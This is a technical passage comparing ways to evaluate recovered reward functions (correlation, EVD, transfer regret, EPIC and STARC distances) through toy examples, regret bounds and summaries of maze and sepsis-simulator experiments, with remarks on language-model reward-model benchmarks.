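| Zero reward | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A recovered reward that doubles the true reward and adds 3 passes every test. Every run has four steps, so the extra 3 per step adds 12 to the return whichever button the agent presses.

A planner using the shaped reward presses L in the source, which is the correct action, so the shaped reward's expected value difference (EVD) is 0. Its correlation with the true reward is slightly negative because its only non-zero entry is at L, where the true reward is a little below its average of 1/6. In the target, the planner still presses L, but L now leads to $y$, so the planner earns no true reward.

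The misplaced reward is the true reward with the 1 moved from $x$ to $y$. The two rewards agree on the forced steps, which supply almost all the variation in both, so their correlation is 0.995. But the agent has no choice at those steps, and at the only step where it does, a planner using the misplaced reward goes to the wrong state in both environments.

The zero reward is constant, so its correlation is undefined and its regret depends on tie-breaking.

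So correlation ranks the misplaced reward far above the shaped one, EVD ranks the shaped one higher, and transfer regret doesn't distinguish between them.

### The sum that a planner compares

Let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be the average number of times that a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run, with later visits discounted if there is a discount. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards:

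$$V_r^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

When a planner compares two policies, only the difference between their visit counts matters. In the source, pressing L instead of R changes the six counts by $(0, 0, 1, -1, 1, -1)$, so the planner presses L if the reward's entries for L and $x$ add up to more than those for R and $y$. In the target, the same switch changes the counts by $(0, 0, 1, -1, -1, 1)$, so the planner presses L if the entries for L and $y$ add up to more than those for R and $x$.

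| Reward | Lead of L over R in the source | Lead of L over R in the target |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 |
| Twice the true reward plus 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 1 |
| Misplaced reward | −1 | 1 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 |

The regret is 0 if a recovered reward's lead has the same sign as the true reward's, and 1 if it has the opposite sign. EVD depends only on the sign in the first column, and transfer regret only on the sign in the second. Correlation compares all six entries one by one, without computing either sum.

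### Changes that one score registers and another does not

Each criterion's score is unaffected by certain changes to the reward. Correlation over state-action pairs stays the same under rescaling and an added constant. EVD stays the same under any change that preserves the sign of the lead, which includes shaping and many other changes. If a recovered reward differs from the true one only by a change that affects one score but not the other, it will score well on the unaffected criterion and may score badly on the other.

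Correlating the returns of whole runs instead of single entries reverses the result for the two contested rewards. The source has only two possible runs, with true returns of 1 and 0. The shaped reward also gives them 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1. The misplaced reward gives them 0 and 1, so the correlation is −1.

EPIC removes shaping before it correlates two rewards, but it still places the misplaced reward closer to the true reward than the shaped one. Over the six transitions that are possible in the source, weighted equally, the misplaced reward has an EPIC distance of 0.08 from the true reward and the shaped reward has a distance of 0.65. EPIC removes only shaping that is harmless under all dynamics. The shaped reward favors pressing L wherever L leads, so it counts as shaping only while L leads to $x$. The misplaced reward's distance is small because of the forced steps again, which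 still dominate after EPIC's conversion.

A similar mismatch occurs with the reward models used to tune language models. Developers mostly judge these by *accuracy*, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as how often the reward model ranks a pair of responses in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy depends only on order, but the result of tuning also depends on the reward's scale, because tuning penalizes the language model for moving away from its original version. In line with this, *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites a finding by Razin and others that the outcome of tuning depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a language model's responses, as well as on accuracy.

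### How much each state counts

The correlation of the misplaced reward depends heavily on the two entries for the forced steps. Removing them lowers it from 0.995 to −0.33, and changing them from 10 and −10 to 100 and −100 raises it to 0.99995. Neither change affects any regret, because every policy passes through the forced steps equally often.

The evaluator sets the weights in a correlation or an error norm by choosing a sample. Regret weights each state by how differently the best policy and the planner's policy visit it. The planner's policy depends on the recovered reward, so the evaluator can't know these weights before planning. A sample that suits one recovered reward may therefore miss states that the agent visits under another.

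Reward models have this problem too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on ready-made pairs of responses, while during tuning the reward model scores only responses that the current language model writes. If the two kinds of response differ substantially, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

*RewardBench 2* reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model works for best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. When the reward model is used to tune a language model, the result also depends on whether the two models descend from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested which accuracy measures predict the true reward that a language model gains from tuning. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than the other measures, and its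 correlation with the gain was negative. Best-of-N sampling only selects among responses of a fixed model, while tuning changes which responses the model writes, so it seems natural that a fixed set of test pairs would predict best-of-N results better than tuning results.

### The jump when two actions swap rank

Correlation and error norms change gradually as the reward changes, but the best policy changes abruptly. Suppose the recovered reward moves gradually from the true reward to the misplaced one as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, giving $1-t$ for leaving $x$ and $t$ for leaving $y$. Between $t = 0.49$ and $t = 0.51$, the correlation with the true reward falls from 0.9988 to 0.9987, while the EVD rises from 0 to 1.

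The jump equals the true difference in value between the two options, so it is tiny when they are almost equally good. In the example, the swap happens at the only choice that matters, so the policy loses all the value it could have achieved.

A softmax planner's choice probabilities change gradually with $t$. At temperature 1, its chance of pressing L falls from 50.5% at $t = 0.49$ to 49.5% at $t = 0.51$.

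In longer runs, small errors can add up and rank a bad route above a good one. If a recovered reward overvalues each of 100 steps on a bad route by 0.01, the route's total is 1 too high. Errors can also cancel, as they do with shaping. The average absolute error over the six entries is 5.5 for twice the true reward plus 3, 3.7 for the shaped reward, 3.5 for the zero reward and only 0.33 for the misplaced reward. By this measure the misplaced reward is at least ten times closer to the true reward than any of the others, but it is the only one whose EVD must be 1.

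### Why a small average error does not guarantee low regret

The misplaced reward is an example of a more general problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) proves that a low average reward error doesn't guarantee low regret. The visit counts show why, and when a guarantee does exist.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the recovered reward $\hat r$. Write $\eta^*$ and $\hat\eta$ for their visit counts. The regret is the sum of $(\eta^* - \hat\eta)\,r$ over all state-action pairs. The corresponding sum with $\hat r$ can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$. Subtracting it gives

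$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \big(\eta^*(s,a) - \hat\eta(s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big).$$

The right-hand side weights the error at each pair by the difference in how often the two policies visit it. An evaluator's average instead weights errors by a distribution $D$, usually that of the data. If $\hat\pi$ visits pairs that $D$ hardly covers, large errors there have almost no effect on the average.

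Suppose the expert in the example has a temperature of 0.1, so it presses R about once in 22,000 runs. An algorithm recovers every entry correctly except the one for leaving $y$, which it sets to 2 instead of 0. The error averaged over the expert's steps is about 0.00002. But R is worth 1 more than L under the recovered reward, so the planner always presses R, and its regret is 1.

A bound does exist if $D$ covers every state-action pair that the two policies visit differently:

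$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_D\,\lvert r - \hat r\rvert, \qquad \kappa = \max_{s,a} \frac{\lvert \eta^*(s,a) - \hat\eta(s,a)\rvert}{D(s,a)}.$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is about 88,000 because the expert leaves $y$ once in 88,000 steps. The average error would have to be below about 0.00001 to rule out the failure. So a small enough error is safe for any fixed distribution that covers everything, but no single threshold is safe for all distributions, because lowering the expert's temperature can bring the average error from the same mistake below any threshold.

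A discount factor below 1 also guarantees that the regret is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the *largest* error, because the visit counts of each policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound needs no assumption about the data, but it has the same weaknesses as Li and colleagues' bound for runs of fixed length. The pessimistic rewards described in the previous section avoid the problem by never overvaluing places where data are scarce.

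A better learning algorithm can't remove the dependence on coverage in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves this for algorithms that learn a reward from a fixed data set, though not specifically from demonstrations. Suppose that no reward in the class $\mathcal{F}$ fits the true reward exactly and that the approximation error is $\varepsilon$. For every learner there is then some true reward that forces a regret of order

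$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C \log \lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}{N}}$$

with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. Here $C$ is larger when the data may cover the relevant behaviour less well, $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards and $N$ is the number of samples. More data reduces the second term but not the first, and poorer coverage increases both. The result even applies to learners that may return rewards outside $\mathcal{F}$. It concerns the worst case, so a particular algorithm may do much better on an ordinary task.

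### Distances that depend on the dynamics

A distance that doesn't depend on the dynamics can't match regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues mention environments where the next state is random regardless of what the agent does. If the rewards depend only on the state, every policy then has the same value, so the regret is zero no matter how much the two rewards differ.

They also give an example of two rewards that look equivalent in one environment but not in another. On a 3-by-3 grid, both rewards lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it better to take a penalty of 1 for walking along the top row than to risk a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. Testing only the policies on the grid without slipping would suggest that the rewards are interchangeable, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

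*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and builds the dynamics into the distance. The name, short for "standardised reward comparison", covers a family of distances computed in three steps. The first step replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping or by redistribution over next states. The normalisation described earlier for Tran and colleagues' off-support scores does this using the value of choosing actions at random, but any other fixed policy would also work. The second step divides the standard version by its size, and the third measures the distance between the results. If the second and third steps both use the Euclidean norm, halving the distance puts it between 0 and 1, as Skalse and Abate do.

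In the example, the standard version of the true reward is 0.5 for L and −0.5 for R in the source, and the reverse in the target. All other entries become zero, so the forced steps no longer count.

| Recovered reward | STARC distance in the source | STARC distance in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the true reward plus 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 1 |
| Misplaced reward | 1 | 1 |
| Zero reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

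The first three rows now match the regrets exactly. The theory assumes $\gamma < 1$, but the calculation also works here because all runs have the same length. The match is exact only because the agent makes a single choice between two actions.

Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about the distance $d$ in any finite environment. If $\pi_2$ scores at least as well as $\pi_1$ under the recovered reward, then

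$$V_r^{\pi_1} - V_r^{\pi_2} \;\le\; U \left(\max_\pi V_r^\pi - \min_\pi V_r^\pi\right) d(r, \hat r),$$

where the constant $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. This covers partly trained policies as well as optimal ones. Conversely, there are always two policies for which the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

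That loss is the largest from any switch between policies that the recovered reward could lead someone to make, so it can be large even when the EVD is zero. In the earlier example with three buttons, a true reward of 3, 2 and 0 and a recovered reward of 3, 0 and 2 have the same best button. Their halved STARC distance is 0.65, because switching from the second button to the third raises the recovered reward but lowers the true reward by 2.

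EPIC's guarantee has a different form. Gleave and colleagues bound the regret of the planner by

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(r, \hat r),$$

where $K$ is the coverage factor described earlier. Skalse and colleagues object to the factor $\lVert r\rVert_2$, the overall size of the true reward, because it can be huge when there is very little for the agent to win or lose. The forced steps are an example. They raise the size of the reward without changing the range of returns, which is why an EPIC distance of 0.08 is compatible with losing everything.

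Skalse and colleagues also checked how well 223 distances predict regret in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and counted only the regret of optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD (an earlier distance that uses the dynamics), and 0.856 for a STARC distance with Euclidean norms. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norms mattered even more for EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with a pair of norms based on the largest entry.

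The distance is harder to estimate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it. The exact distance is 0, on a scale from 0 to 2. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. That doesn't explain why their estimate for the negated reward was 1.71, when the exact distance is 2. Independent noise in the estimates of the two rewards being compared would move both distances towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimated distances still ranked the rewards in the right order.

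### The same rewards scored several ways in a maze

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC distances with actual returns in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used, where a wall's position differs between the source and target environments. They trained four reward models. One was fitted directly to the true reward's values, another was trained on comparisons between short trajectories, and two came from adversarial IRL (AIRL), one with a state-only reward and the other with a state-action reward. They added a hand-made reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

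They then trained new policies on each reward with PPO, using nine seeds in each maze. The table shows EPIC distances from the true reward over three samples of transitions from the source, and average true returns. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return in the source | Return in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | <0.0001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
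| Fitted to true values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance led to good returns in both mazes, and those with a large distance led to bad ones. The comparison is uneven, though, because the first two methods had access to the true reward through labels or comparisons, while AIRL had only demonstrations. Two of the rewards were also very good and two very bad, so almost any sensible distance would separate them.

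The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05 in the source, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. Judging the rewards by these policies would have made them look excellent. The retrained policies failed in the source as well, so the moved wall can't be the main reason they failed in the target. Fu and colleagues' own state-only reward had transferred well in this maze, so the result probably reflects this training run and implementation more than state-only rewards in general.

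Distance and return rank the two good rewards in opposite order. The reward learned from comparisons is farther from the true reward than the fitted one is, but it gave the best return in the target, even compared with the true reward. The 95% intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 for the reward learned from comparisons, −7.14 to −5.82 for the true one). No reward can have a better optimal policy than the true reward, so the difference must come from training, and PPO apparently learned more easily from a slightly wrong reward.

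Mirage's error goes undetected when the sample misses the state where it differs from the true reward. The expert never goes near the mirage, so Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's transitions. Random exploration rarely reaches the mirage because it is far away, on the other side of the wall. Only the mixture, which switches between expert and random actions, gets past the wall and then strays from the goal often enough to reveal the error.

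A bad sample can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the fitted reward's distance rose to 0.705, above the 0.558 of the AIRL state-action reward. Retraining has this weakness too. It exposed Mirage because PPO found the mirage, but as Gleave and colleagues note, any test that treats the reward as a black box is informative only about the transitions it visits.

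### Reward error and target regret in a sepsis simulator

Hao and colleagues report both reward error in the source and regret in the target for the joint method of reward transfer described earlier. They used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight actions, one for each combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The target has slightly different clinical transition probabilities, with an average total variation distance of 0.015 from the source, and a different discount factor and temperature.

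They compare the usual two-stage method (*modular*) with their joint method (*coupled*) and with *coupled-offset*, which starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction. The table gives averages over ten data sets and ten training seeds, with 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. All errors are mean squared errors.

| Method | Reward error, source | Action-value error, target | State-value error, target | Regret, target |
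|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 5.63 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 4.76 | 3.17 | 6.74 | 0.168 |
| Coupled-offset | 18.62 | 3.26 | 6.42 | 0.168 |

Coupled-offset has more than three times the reward error of the modular method but slightly less regret. Its reward error is almost four times that of the coupled method, but their regret is the same to three decimal places.

The large reward error arises because the method fixes the reward for giving no treatment and calculates every other reward as a difference from it. A mistake in the estimate for no treatment therefore enters the reward of every other action in that state. The squared error of the estimates for no treatment was 489 with coupled-offset and 122 with the coupled method. When weighted by the source data, the two methods' errors on these estimates were nearly equal, so the large mistakes must lie mostly where the data have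 little weight. Subtraction then spreads them to the rewards of actions that the data do cover.

The regrets are close because the three methods choose nearly the same actions. Hao and colleagues split the state-value error into two parts, one from wrong value estimates for the chosen actions and one from choosing different actions. The second part was about 0.016 for every method. The coupled method cut the state-value error by 92% but regret by less than 2%, because overestimating every action in a state by the same amount doesn't change which one has the highest estimated value.

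Their theory bounds regret by the error in the target's action values, not by the reward error. Regret is at most a constant times the root-mean-square action-value error if the data cover the states and actions the best target policy visits and that policy gives every action some minimum probability. The constant grows with longer horizons, lower temperatures and poorer coverage. The bound is consistent with the table, where both coupled methods have lower action-value error and lower regret than the modular one.

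For the coupled methods, the policy comes from action values fitted jointly with the reward, and nobody tested the reported reward by fixing it and planning a new policy from it. The regret of 0.168 therefore measures the joint solution. The coupled-offset reward has an error of 18.62 and could do worse by itself in a standard transfer test. Hao and colleagues also measure regret under the normalised reward they treat as the truth. They use the simulator's own outcomes, such as a patient's discharge, only to construct the expert.
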